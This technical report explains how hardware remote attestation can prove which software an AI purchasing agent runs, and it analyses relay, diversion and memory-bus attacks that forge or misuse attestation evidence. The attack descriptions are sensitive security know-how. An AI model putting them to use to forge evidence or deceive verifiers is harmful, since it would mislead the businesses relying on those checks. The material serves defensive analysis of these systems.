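Next, the virtual machine creates a key pair. The verifier sends it a nonce, which is an unpredictable, single-use number. The machine calculates SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key), a 64-byte hash that exactly fills the field AMD reserves for the caller's data. Powell describes putting the hash of a public key in this field. The firmware doesn't interpret the field's contents, so the verifier and the agent have to agree on what goes there.

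The machine sends this value to the security processor over an encrypted channel that the hypervisor can't read, or alter without being detected. According to AMD's firmware specification, the processor returns a 1,184-byte report containing the caller's data, the launch digest, the machine's security settings, firmware version numbers and a signature. The host can also request a report about the machine, but the firmware then fills the caller's data field with zeros, so the host can't attach its own key this way.

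The signing key normally belongs to the individual chip, which derives it from a built-in secret and the version numbers of its firmware and microcode. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key. The hypervisor can make the chip report an older firmware version than the one installed, but never a newer one. A host therefore can't make the chip report a security fix that hasn't been installed.

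AWS uses chip-specific keys only where a customer has a physical machine to itself. On shared machines, the signature comes from a key that AMD derives for the cloud provider. This signature doesn't identify a particular chip, but it can still be traced to AMD's root certificate.

### The acceptance rule

The verifier accepts the report only if every one of these checks succeeds:

`accept = chain ∧ signature ∧ fresh ∧ firmware ∧ settings ∧ measurement`

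| Check | Requirement | What would pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | The signing key's certificate leads to AMD's root, and AMD has revoked nothing on the way | A report signed with a key the attacker made up |
| Signature | The signature on the report is valid | A genuine report with an edited measurement |
| Fresh | The caller's data equals SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key), for a recent, unused nonce | Last month's report |
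| Firmware | The version numbers are at or above a chosen minimum | A genuine chip with a known security hole |
| Settings | Debugging is off and no migration agent is allowed | Approved software whose memory outsiders can read or export |
| Measurement | The launch digest is in the set of reference values | Any other software on a genuine chip |

Software that checks only the signature and certificates would accept any program that runs on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP. The settings that allow debugging and a migration agent are easy to forget because they don't change the software. With debugging allowed, the hypervisor can ask the firmware to decrypt the virtual machine's memory. A migration agent can move a running virtual machine elsewhere. *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, Edgeless Systems' documentation for a commercial product, requires both settings to be off.

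Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested a smaller version of this rule using a software imitation of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps measurements in registers and signs them. One register represented the agent's model file, and the caller's data included a hash of the agent's action record. The checker accepted a good report. When Sokolov changed the value in the model register, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched the reference values. An old report failed against a new nonce, and a genuine report failed with a forged action record attached.

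The test shows that a verifier can distinguish these failures. C should want to know which one occurred, because a stale report may just mean a slow connection, whereas a wrong measurement means the machine loaded something else. The test can't show how well real hardware protects its keys, because it used an imitation chip, and Sokolov changed a stand-in value rather than measuring a real model.

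A nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce, but the values in the report may be much older, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. If B started the virtual machine three weeks ago, a report signed now still contains the launch digest from three weeks ago.

In the passport model, C also has to check the age of the result. Suppose the verifier issues a result at 09:00 that is valid for an hour, but C only accepts results up to ten minutes old. C should reject an order that arrives with this result at 09:25, even though the result hasn't expired.

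An accepted report also doesn't show who is running the machine. If B publishes its image, a stranger can start the same image on another AMD server and get the same measurement. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about laptops, noting that a company may not want every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer on its network, only the ones it owns. C needs B's credential as well as the report, and has to check that both belong to the same machine.

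### Evidence from different makers

AMD's is one of several systems that C might encounter. They differ in what they measure and in who signs.

| System | What it measures | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | The virtual machine's initial memory, plus four registers that software can extend later | An Intel program in its own protected area of the same processor, with a key that Intel certifies |
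| AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine's initial memory | AMD's security processor, with a chip key or a cloud provider's key |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The image, with separate values for kernel and application; also the parent machine's role and identifier, and the certificate that signed the image | AWS's Nitro hypervisor |
| NVIDIA GPU | The graphics processor's firmware and settings | The graphics processor, with a key that NVIDIA certifies |

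Intel calls a protected virtual machine a "trust domain", which has nothing to do with the SPIFFE term.

With Nitro Enclaves, the cloud operator, AWS, signs the evidence. This can still protect C if B's staff tamper with the agent, because they don't control the hypervisor. But it gives C no independent evidence about AWS, whereas AMD's and Intel's systems are meant to provide such evidence about the cloud operator. If C already trusts AWS with its ordering system, it may not mind trusting AWS about B's agent too.

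NVIDIA's evidence covers neither the program nor the model that the graphics processor runs, so it is mainly a supplement. If B ran a model on its own graphics processors, the verifier would need evidence from the confidential virtual machine and from each graphics processor, and a way to tell that they belong together. Secret Network links the two by putting the nonce from the graphics processor's evidence into the caller's field of the AMD report. Birkholz and colleagues call such a combination a composite device, in which one component collects evidence from the others.

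To accept evidence from several makers, C's verifier needs each maker's root certificate, software to read each format and a policy for each set of settings. It also needs separate reference values, because the same agent program gives unrelated measurements on an AMD machine and in a Nitro enclave. Much of this is manual work. AWS's own key service can check Nitro documents, but according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, outside services must build their own policies and checks.

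If B starts an AWS enclave in debug mode, the enclave still produces an attestation document, but AWS sets the measurements in it to zero. If somebody left zeros as a placeholder in the verifier's list of reference values, the verifier would accept every debug enclave.

C can avoid most of the work by using a verifier that translates the different kinds of evidence into one result format. C then needs to trust only the verifier's key. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2024) proposes common elements for such results, so that a receiver can apply consistent policies to a mix of hardware. Sokolov lists the draft's four grades as none, affirming, warning and contraindicated. However, "affirming" could describe either an AMD report that excludes the cloud operator or a Nitro document that the operator signed. For large orders, C should ask the verifier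 to name the type of hardware and the signer as well as the grade.

### From a hash to reviewed source code

An AMD measurement is a string of 96 hexadecimal digits. It identifies certain bytes but doesn't reveal what they do. If B supplies both the evidence and the reference value, a match tells C that B is running the image B said it would run. C can detect an unannounced change, but it has no reason yet to think that the agent respects a price limit. For that, C needs a series of links:

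1. The report contains measurement M.
2. Image I, started on this type of machine, produces M.
3. The build process made I from version S of the source code.
4. Someone C trusts has reviewed S and found that it enforces the price limit.

Anyone who has the image and knows the launch settings can check the second link by repeating the calculation. On AMD machines, for instance, the number of virtual processors affects the digest. The third link is harder to check because compiling the same source twice often gives different bytes. Compilers and packaging tools insert the current time or a directory name, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them.

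A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone with the same source, tools and settings gets an identical image. An auditor can then build B's agent and calculate the expected measurement without relying on B's build server. Making a complete virtual machine reproducible takes considerable effort, because the kernel and every library must be reproducible too.

If B can't do that, it can offer signed build provenance, a statement from a build service that an output with a given hash came from a given source version. Three open projects cover different parts of this. The in-toto project defines a format for the statement. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard the provenance would be to forge. Build level 1 requires only that the provenance exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds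 from one another and keep the signing key away from the build's own scripts. Sigstore lets the build service sign with a certificate that lasts about ten minutes and records the signature in a public log, so B has no long-lived signing key to protect.

In-toto and SLSA call these statements "attestations", but no hardware is involved, and C relies on the build service. An intruder who controls the service can sign a false statement about an image. With reproducible builds, an auditor who rebuilds the image would get a copy that differs from B's.

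Both methods also depend on reviewers reading the same source that the build used. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. The script that activated the backdoor was in the project's release archives but not in its public repository, so someone who reviewed only the repository would have missed it. Rebuilding from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

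### Updates, scripts and files loaded later

B will probably change its agent every few days, and the kernel and libraries need security updates on their own schedules. Each change produces a new measurement. If C's verifier is late to add new reference values, it rejects genuine agents. If it is late to remove old ones, an attacker can start an old, vulnerable version and still pass attestation.

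Combining all the software into a single digest makes this worse. Suppose C accepts four recent versions each of the firmware, kernel and agent. The verifier then needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 reference values if all three go into one digest, but only 12 if each has a separate register.

C can avoid tracking B's individual releases by checking a signature instead of a measurement. B can give AMD's firmware a signed block that states the expected measurement, and the firmware refuses to start a machine that doesn't match. The report then contains a hash of B's signing key and the image's version number, so C can accept any image B signed from version 12 onwards. Nitro's measurement of the signing certificate allows a similar rule. The drawback is that C no longer checks each release. It would have accepted the one in which B's engineers accidentally removed the price limit, because B would have signed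 it like any other.

Another way is to stop measuring the part that changes, as AWS does with the virtual TPM it offers for its ordinary cloud machines. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the two registers that usually record the early boot code contain constant values so that AWS can update this code safely. A verifier therefore can't use them to tell which version ran and has to rely on AWS for that code.

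Many agents are written in Python or JavaScript, so the processor runs an interpreter that reads the agent's code as data. If the measured image includes that code, the measurement covers it. But suppose B's image contains Linux, Python and a short script that downloads the latest version of the agent at startup. The measurement is then the same whatever the script downloads, so it proves only that the downloader is genuine. It also doesn't cover plug-ins or configuration files that the agent fetches while it works.

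B can fix part of this by having the measured startup script hash each download before running it. The script can then either refuse unexpected files or add the hash to a register. Intel provides four extendable registers for this. AMD's report has no equivalent, but Powell notes that the field the caller fills in can be used to authenticate the key of a virtual TPM inside the machine, and the virtual TPM has such registers. Linux can also measure files automatically as programs open them.

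The verifier then gets a log of files along with the register, and repeats the extend operations to check that the log is complete. It needs a reference value for every entry, which could mean thousands for an ordinary Linux system, and it has to trust the kernel to do the measuring. This method doesn't record code that goes straight from the network into the interpreter's memory, because that code never becomes a file.

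### A program exploited while running

Suppose B's build is reproducible, an auditor has reviewed the source, and every script is in the image. A supplier then sends the sourcing agent a quotation as a malformed PDF. The file triggers a memory error in the library that reads it, and the attacker takes control of the agent's process.

The launch digest doesn't change, because the machine started from the approved image. The verifier can send a new nonce and get a new report that passes every check in the acceptance rule. If the attacker gains administrator rights inside the virtual machine, they can also request reports themselves, with their own public key in the caller's field. Automata's *AMD SEV-SNP* documentation warns that attestation proves properties of the launched environment, but not that the application is free of bugs.

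Measuring files while the virtual machine runs would help if the attacker saved a new program to disk and ran it, but an attack that stays in the agent's memory leaves no new file to measure. B can reduce the risk by leaving out software the agent doesn't need and making the file system read-only. B can also restart the virtual machine regularly from the approved image, which removes an intruder who changed only its memory.

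AMD's report has no field for the launch time, so the verifier can't directly check that B restarts the machine. But the report contains an identifier that the firmware creates for each virtual machine and keeps until the machine stops. If the verifier sees the same identifier on 1 October and 20 October, the machine has been running for at least 19 days, and C could refuse its orders until B restarts it. Restarting doesn't fix the faulty PDF library, though, so the attacker can send the same quotation again the next morning.

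## How is attestation evidence tied to a particular connection, credential or request?

A report from an approved machine and a credential in the name of B's sourcing agent can both be genuine and still come from two different computers. An intruder who obtains both can make C believe that the approved software sent an order, without forging anything.

### A relay, message by message

Suppose an intruder has copied the sourcing agent's private key from B and written a different agent that ignores price limits and runs on a rented machine with no protected hardware. C asks each caller for a credential and for evidence containing a fresh nonce.

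1. The intruder's agent connects to C, presents B's certificate and proves that it holds the key.
2. C sends a nonce.
3. The intruder's agent connects to the machine where the genuine sourcing agent runs, poses as a verifier and passes on C's nonce.
4. The genuine machine's processor signs a report with this nonce in the caller's field, and the machine returns the report.
5. The intruder's agent forwards the report to C.
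6. C's verifier finds the certificate chain, signature, nonce, settings and measurement all in order, so C accepts the order.

If B's machine rejects requests from unknown clients, but B has published its image, the intruder can run a copy of the image on another AMD server and get the report there. The nonce shows that the report is new, but doesn't tie it to a particular connection.

The procedure in the previous section mostly closes this gap, because the machine puts a hash of the nonce and its own public key in the field. C can then require the caller to prove that it holds the matching private key. The intruder has the private key for B's certificate but not the one created inside the virtual machine. If B uses a single key for both purposes, an intruder who steals it can prove possession in both cases.

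### Cuckoos and diversions

This trick predates confidential virtual machines. In 2008 the security researcher Bryan Parno described a "cuckoo attack" on Trusted Platform Modules. A user asks the chip in their computer for a report to check whether the computer is infected. Malware on the computer forwards the request to a chip in a machine the attacker owns, which has loaded clean software. The report is genuine but describes the wrong computer. Checking it against the manufacturer's root certificate doesn't expose the switch, because both chips are real. The user has to learn the right chip's public key in a way the malware can't interfere with, and one of Parno's suggestions was a code printed on the computer's case.

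C can't read a label in cloud 2's data centre. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a signed equivalent. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier, and the verifier compares it with the identifier in the evidence. In Sakurai's prototype, the comparison added about 5 milliseconds to verification. But B rents its machines, so cloud 2 would sign the certificate, and another cloud 2 customer could run B's image and still pass the check.

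*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes the diversion attack, which concerns the caller's side of a connection. In our example, Firm A's purchasing agent connects to B's sourcing agent and sends it Ana's price limit. If the purchasing agent checks only that the other end runs the approved image, anyone who controls the network can, without stealing a key, redirect the connection to any machine that runs this image in a TEE.

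That is a risk, even though the approved software should treat Ana's data the same way everywhere. Sardar and colleagues point out that an attacker who has compromised one TEE anywhere could use it against all such connections. In our example, the attacker could read the limit and make the best offer come in just under 5,000 euros.

Sakurai argues that a diversion matters only if the attacker can physically tamper with the other machine, because every instance that passes attestation is equally trustworthy. This holds if the measurement covers everything the caller cares about, but in B's case it probably doesn't. A stranger could run a copy of the agent that loads the stranger's own list of suppliers after it starts, and Firm A has a contract with B, not with the stranger.

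### What goes into the caller's field

Attested TLS combines remote attestation with a TLS connection so that one side can check that the connection ends inside the machine described in the evidence.

How evidence can be tied to a connection depends on how TLS 1.3 sets up its keys. The client picks a secret number x and sends the key share X = gˣ. The server picks y and sends Y = gʸ. Each side can calculate gˣʸ from its own secret and the other's share, but an eavesdropper who sees only X and Y can't. Both sides derive the encryption keys from gˣʸ and the messages they have exchanged. The server also signs the handshake with its certificate's private key. It uses that key for many connections, whereas x and y are normally new for each one.

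| Content of the caller's field | What a valid report shows | What an intruder needs to pass as the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | An approved machine made the report recently | Access to any approved machine |
| Hash of a reusable public key | An approved machine vouched for this key at some point | The private key and a copy of the report |
| Nonce and hash of a reusable public key | An approved machine vouched for this key recently | The private key and a way to pass the nonce to the machine |
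| Hash of this connection's key share Y | An approved machine vouched for this share | The secret y, or control of the software that fills in the field |
| Value derived from the session's secrets | The machine took part in this session | The session's secrets, or control of the software that fills in the field |

The machine can produce the evidence before, during or after the handshake. Intel's RA-TLS produces it before. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) says that RA-TLS embeds the attestation report in an extension field of an ordinary certificate. Existing TLS software can carry such a certificate, and B could reuse it for many connections. But the report is made before the client can send a nonce, so it could be of any age.

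To get fresh evidence during the handshake, the client puts a nonce in its first message and the server requests a report before it replies with its certificate, which slows the connection. Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, reports Markus Rudy's preliminary test of the Edgeless Systems implementation. The median time from opening the connection to delivering the evidence was 140 milliseconds on AMD SEV-SNP and 1,020 milliseconds on Intel TDX, and verifying the Intel evidence took another 340 milliseconds. A plain connection to a neighbouring machine took less than 2 milliseconds. Rudy also found failures hard to debug, because TLS error messages have little room to explain why a remote check failed.

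In the third arrangement, both sides complete a normal handshake and then derive a value from the session's secrets. The machine puts this value in its report, and the client sends no sensitive data until a verifier has accepted the report. TLS doesn't change, and the client can ask for another report hours later on the same connection. However, the application, or something in front of it, has to hold back the data. Yaroslav Rosomakho, another participant in the IETF discussion, objected that a delay just after a connection opens can disrupt a real-time application more than a slow handshake would. Sardar, who favours attestation after the handshake, thinks a separate layer between TLS and the application would solve this.

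### What the formal analyses found

*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) explains the method behind the work on diversion. Sardar and his co-authors modelled the protocols in ProVerif, a program that tries to prove a security property or find an attack, assuming that the attacker can read, block and alter everything on the network. They also let the attacker obtain various private keys, to see which guarantees would still hold. They assumed that the verifier has the right reference values, and they did not model software that changes between the check and its use.

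One of the properties is that evidence belongs to a single session. Simplifying the notation, for any evidence e and session secrets s and s′:

`Client(e, s) ∧ Server(e, s′) → s = s′`

If the client and the server associate the same evidence with a session, it must be the same session. A relay violates this property because the client and the server each have a separate session with the intruder, yet both associate the same evidence with their session.

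The analysis covered RA-TLS and an IETF draft that requests evidence during the handshake.

| Property | RA-TLS | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the evidence | Holds | Holds |
| The evidence is fresh | Fails | Holds |
| The client knows which server it reached | Fails | Fails |
| The evidence belongs to this session | Fails | Fails |

Both protocols send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate and sign the handshake with a newly created key. The client therefore never checks the server's long-term identity, which makes diversion possible.

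Sardar compares five fixes. In one, the server signs the handshake twice, once with a certified long-term key and once with the key named in the evidence. All five let the client identify the server. Only one, which also adds to the evidence a value derived from the handshake's secrets, ties the evidence to the shared secret gˣʸ. Even that fix doesn't tie it to the key that later encrypts application data.

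The fixes also raise a question that Muhammad Usama Sardar put to an IETF working group: how does a certified long-term key get into the confidential virtual machine? If cloud 2's host supplied the key, the host could keep a copy.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) looked for relay attacks, using a model in which they had already fixed the diversion attack. They tested seven choices for the caller's field in evidence produced during the handshake: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, a value called the early exporter, and three combinations. Using ProVerif, they found a relay attack on every one. In an ordinary first connection, anyone on the network can compute the early exporter, because TLS derives it from the client's unencrypted opening message.

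The attacks have had practical consequences. *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes one such attack on Cocos AI, a system for running AI on confidential machines, and rates its severity 7.5 out of 10. An intruder who extracts the machine's temporary TLS key can relay the session, because the evidence is bound to that key and not to the TLS channel. Sardar and colleagues report that the IETF draft's authors withdrew it in July 2026, and that Privasys, another vendor, switched to attestation after the handshake in September. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar's talk on both sets of attacks, adds that Meta's AI was also vulnerable and that the security company Trail of Bits had missed the problem in an extensive review.

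Vendors dispute some of the conclusions drawn from this research. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the findings but argues that the flaw lies in one way of building the protocol, not in the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna has an interest in that conclusion, but the analyses support it. The relay attack on Cocos AI also requires a private key from inside the protected machine, which would be hard for an intruder to obtain.

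Sakurai considers such a leak possible only through a physical attack, since a TEE doesn't guarantee protection against bugs in the workload. This is too narrow for C, because the malformed quotation in the previous section gave an attacker control of the agent's process and any key in its memory. Sardar and colleagues mention poor random numbers as another way a key could leak. Some AMD processors had a fault that could produce predictable values, though nobody has shown that it exposed a key in an attested TLS product. Evidence tied to a session can't prevent either kind of leak, but it limits what an attacker can do with a stolen key on later connections.

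No standard settles this yet. The charter of SEAT, the responsible IETF group, forbids changes to existing TLS messages or to TLS key derivation, which rules out some of the fixes. On 24 October 2026, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* listed one adopted document, on goals and use cases, and the competing protocols were still individual drafts. One of them succeeds the withdrawn draft, and Sardar and colleagues say it remains open to relay attacks unless the two sides attest again after the handshake.

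### TLSLatch

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, try to tie evidence to a session without changing TLS, the certificates or the application. Their system, TLSLatch, has a program inside the server's virtual machine that watches outgoing handshakes. When it sees a key share Y, it checks that the share came from a live connection on that machine. It then requests a report containing

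`b = H(server role, group, Y)`

where the group is the set of mathematical parameters for the key exchange.

On the client, a gate lets the opening message through and holds back everything after it. The client calculates b from the Y it received and compares b with the report. If they match and the evidence is acceptable, the client opens the gate. TLS checks the certificate as usual, and later traffic bypasses the gate.

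An intruder who has stolen only the certificate's key could send the client their own share, but the program in the genuine machine won't attest to it. They could instead forward the genuine machine's share, but they can't calculate the encryption keys without y. Sardar and colleagues maintain that evidence must contain a shared secret to prevent relays, whereas Y is public. TLSLatch's security therefore depends on the program that fills in the field and on the kernel and TLS library around it, so the measurement has to cover all three. TLSLatch also doesn't protect against an intruder who has both the certificate's key and a compromised machine that the client's policy accepts.

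TLSLatch adds little time to each connection. A one-kilobyte request took 6.1 milliseconds on Linux, 13.0 on Windows and 10.5 on macOS, 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds more than with ordinary TLS. For 64 megabytes, the increase was between 0.4% and 4.6%, because TLSLatch's extra steps run only once per connection.

Producing a report takes about 3.4 milliseconds, which limits how many requests a busy server can handle on new connections. With 64 requests at a time, each on a new connection, TLSLatch handled 271 a second, against roughly 3,100 for ordinary TLS. A batch version reached 2,894 by letting data through before attestation, then attesting to many connections together. On average it confirmed the oldest connection in a batch 4.4 to 4.7 seconds later, by which time the purchasing agent would already have disclosed Ana's limit.

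These tests used confidential virtual machines on Hygon processors, with network delays of about a millisecond or less. Rudy's 140 milliseconds on AMD covered opening the connection as well as the evidence, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the overhead could be much larger on other systems.

Attesting the server protects Firm A when it contacts B. C is the server in its connection with B's agent, so it needs evidence about the client. TLSLatch can attest both ends, and doing so took 8.9 milliseconds for a one-kilobyte exchange. But if B's outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that terminates TLS connections, the key share C receives belongs to the proxy, and evidence from the agent's machine won't match it.

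In that case B can tie the evidence to the request instead. The agent can sign the order with the key named in its evidence, and the signature stays valid through the proxy as long as nobody rewrites the parts it covers. Or the machine can put a hash of the order in the caller's field, much as Sokolov did with an agent's action record. With this second method, an intruder who has copied a key still needs the approved machine to produce a report for each order. Even if a report takes a second rather than a few milliseconds, C could reasonably ask for one before accepting an order for 4,720 euros' worth of bearings, though probably not for every price enquiry.

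### Attesting once for an ordinary credential

If C does not want to handle attestation, B's agent can present its evidence to a credential issuer and get an ordinary certificate or WIMSE token in return. Sakurai describes a SPIRE plug-in by Pontes and colleagues that works this way on AMD machines. The SPIRE server checks the virtual machine's attestation report before it issues the usual SPIFFE credential. C needs no AMD root certificate, reference values or new software, and gateways cause only the problems they would cause for any credential.

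The relay attack can still happen when the issuer grants the credential. An intruder sends the issuer a genuine machine's report with a certificate request for the intruder's own key. If the issuer checks the report and the request separately, both pass, and the intruder gets a certificate that C will accept from any computer. Reddy (2026) announces a draft on this threat and proposes binding the key in the certificate to the attested state of the platform.

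Even if the issuer gets this right, nobody checks the hardware when the agent uses the certificate. In Gu and colleagues' comparison of designs, an intruder who steals a key certified in this way can use it on ordinary hardware. B should therefore also make sure the key stays inside the virtual machine.

Each copy of an agent should have its own key and its own attestation, though the copies' credentials can all contain the same agent name. B might run ten copies of its sourcing agent to handle the load. If they share a key, a report from one copy appears to cover the other nine, including any that B started on an unprotected machine.

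The larger drawback is that C has to trust the issuer's check. If B runs the issuer, an administrator at B could add a rule that issues the same identifier without attestation, and C would see an identical certificate. Some of the WIMSE drafts would put attestation information in the token. This could make C partly independent of the issuer again if a verifier that C trusts has signed the attestation result and the result is tied to the same key as the token. Otherwise B could attach one machine's good result to another machine's token.

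### Ten minutes into a one-hour credential

Evidence can also become outdated because, as Sardar notes, attestation provides guarantees about a machine's state only at the time of signing. Suppose B's machine signs a report at 09:00 and the issuer immediately grants a one-hour certificate. At 09:10 an engineer logs in and replaces the agent with a version that has no price limit.

| Time | What happens | What C can tell from the certificate |
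|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The issuer accepts the report and grants the certificate | The certificate is valid |
| 09:10 | The engineer replaces the agent | Nothing has changed |
| 09:30 | The agent asks for a new certificate, and the issuer requests a new report | The old certificate is still valid |
| 10:00 | The old certificate expires | C rejects it |

The result of the 09:30 renewal depends on what the machine measures. If the report contains only the launch digest, the measurement is the same as at 09:00, so the issuer grants another certificate. The altered agent can keep renewing until somebody restarts the machine. If the machine also records new program files in an extendable register, the issuer can detect the change and refuse. But the old certificate still works until 10:00, so C remains exposed for 50 minutes after the change.

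More generally, if a credential lasts L minutes and the software changes t minutes after the report, C may accept the altered agent for another L − t minutes. Exchanging the credential for another can extend this period. If the agent uses its certificate at 09:59 to get an access token that lasts an hour, it has access until 10:59, 109 minutes after the change.

B could use five-minute certificates and produce a new report for each. The exposure would then last at most five minutes, if the measurement covers the change and nobody exchanges the certificate for something longer-lived. But if the issuer were down for more than a few minutes, all of B's agents would lose access. Alternatively, the credential could include the time of the report, and C could require a recent report only for large orders.

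Attesting each connection doesn't avoid the problem either. In TLSLatch, later requests on an open connection rely on the original check. If B's agent had connected at 09:00 and kept the connection open, C would have no new evidence at 09:10. Under a protocol that attests after the handshake, C could ask for another report before accepting the order.

The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues leaves such choices largely to whoever runs the issuer. The March 2026 version treated attestation as a separate layer, but the July version makes it one optional form of posture assessment. An issuer can follow the July version and grant a certificate after looking up only a Kubernetes service account. If C wants hardware evidence behind the certificate, C has to agree separately with B on that requirement and on how old the evidence may be.

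## How reliable is hardware evidence when someone controls the machine?

C's verifier recognises genuine evidence by its signature, so every check described so far depends on the signing key staying inside the processor. An attacker who extracts the key from one server can use an ordinary laptop to write and sign a report that lists C's latest nonce, the measurement of B's approved agent, debugging as switched off and the newest firmware version. Unless the chip maker has revoked the key, the report passes the acceptance rule even if a different program is sending the order. Tying the evidence to a connection doesn't help, because the attacker also chooses what goes in the caller's field.

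If C accepts B's measurement on any genuine chip, the forger can pick a chip they can tamper with, even one in a server that belongs to neither B nor cloud 2. An outsider would still need B's credential to pose as the sourcing agent. B already has that credential, so a dishonest B could buy one server, extract its key and pass off any software as the approved agent.

### Encrypted memory that repeats itself

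In autumn 2025 two groups of researchers published three attacks on the link between processor and memory: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. A server with a TEE encrypts protected data before sending it to the memory modules. On current machines the result depends on only three things:

`ciphertext = E(key, address, data)`

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. Someone watching the connection can't decrypt it but can see that a value has repeated. If the value is one of a few known possibilities, the observer can work out which ciphertext represents each one, and this can be enough to recover a secret key while the program signs with it.

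The PC version of Intel's SGX, an older TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine, didn't have this weakness because it varied the encryption at every write. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues link the move away from that design to memory capacity. The older design covered 512 megabytes, and servers needed a terabyte.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
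| Stated equipment cost | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Affected systems | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the researchers obtained | Read and write access to protected memory | Intel attestation keys | Intel attestation keys; on AMD, a program's signing keys |

All three attacks require physical access to the server to attach a small device to its memory. TEE.fail also requires control of the host's operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a description of it as a three-minute attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, estimates about 15 minutes. The cost of the equipment surprised people more than the time, because an earlier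 estimate was around $170,000.

The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network, which then sent them the secret seed its members share. TEE.fail forged a TDX report containing nonsensical measurements, and it still verified at Intel's highest trust level. SGX and TDX both failed because they rely on the same Intel program to certify their signing keys, and that program's key passes through main memory.

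Chuang and colleagues took keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine, but they don't report extracting AMD's signing key, which is in a separate security processor. An attacker who used the same method on the machine running B's agent could steal the private key that matches a genuine report and sign orders with it, but couldn't forge reports about other software.

Battering RAM also got around an earlier fix. After a 2024 attack called BadRAM, AMD's firmware began checking at startup whether two memory addresses lead to the same place, and the attestation report now records that the check finished. The Battering RAM device behaves normally until an attacker makes it malicious "with just a flip of a switch" (The Hacker News, 2025), so a machine can correctly pass the startup check and still be attacked later.

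### Borrowed evidence from a graphics processor

NVIDIA's graphics processors sign their evidence with their own keys, but the researchers didn't need to extract those keys. They presented evidence from a graphics processor in a different computer as if it came from their own. One of the programs they tested this on, a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

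Normally the attested software on the main processor prevents this, because it collects the evidence from the graphics processor it actually uses. If the main processor's report is forged, C doesn't know what software collected the evidence. Secret Network's method of putting the graphics processor's nonce into the main processor's report would presumably fail too, since a forger can copy the nonce. If Provider B claimed to run its model on attested graphics processors, that claim would be no stronger than the main processor's evidence.

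### Software attacks in 2026

Two attacks on AMD processors in 2026 needed no physical access. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one of them, Fabricked, in which a malicious host interferes with the routing of memory traffic while the machine starts. AMD designed SEV-SNP to resist malicious hosts, but Tom's Hardware reports that this attack lets the host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, with a success rate of 100%.

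The other attack concerns the way AMD ties signing keys to firmware versions. Each chip has a secret root seed. Simplified to a single component with versions from 0 to 255, the root is s(255), and the others follow by hashing:

`s(v − 1) = H(s(v))`

Firmware of version v receives a seed, s(v), from which it can calculate the seeds of older versions but not newer ones, so an attacker who breaks version 10 can't sign as version 11. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. With the root seed they could calculate the signing key for every version, so the minimum version set in C's verifier no longer matters.

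AMD replied that the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. Its *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a legacy attack that AMD's firmware has blocked since 2021. Shen and Qin also quote AMD's answer about the second step, in which an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket".

This is a good answer for an honest operator who keeps the firmware up to date, but a poor one for C, because a dishonest host can reinstall the old firmware. Shen and Qin explain that the code that loads the firmware is permanently built into the chip and does not block older versions. The host can extract the seed under the old firmware and then claim to be running the newest.

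AMD certifies each processor family under a separate intermediate key (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). C's verifier could therefore respond by rejecting Milan's intermediate key, but that would also shut out every honest Milan machine.

A host can sometimes mislead C without any key. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware and can contain code that the guest's kernel runs. The BadAML attack used these tables to reach protected memory. According to the Ritual engineer's post, Google Cloud passed these tables to its confidential machines without publishing signed reference values for them. In such an attack, the report would be genuine and the launch digest correct, but the host would have added code that the digest didn't cover.

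### "Out of scope"

The chip makers responded to the memory attacks by saying they had never promised to stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for another attack. Intel said much the same about WireTap and Battering RAM, and didn't plan to enter them in the public catalogue of flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change that position.

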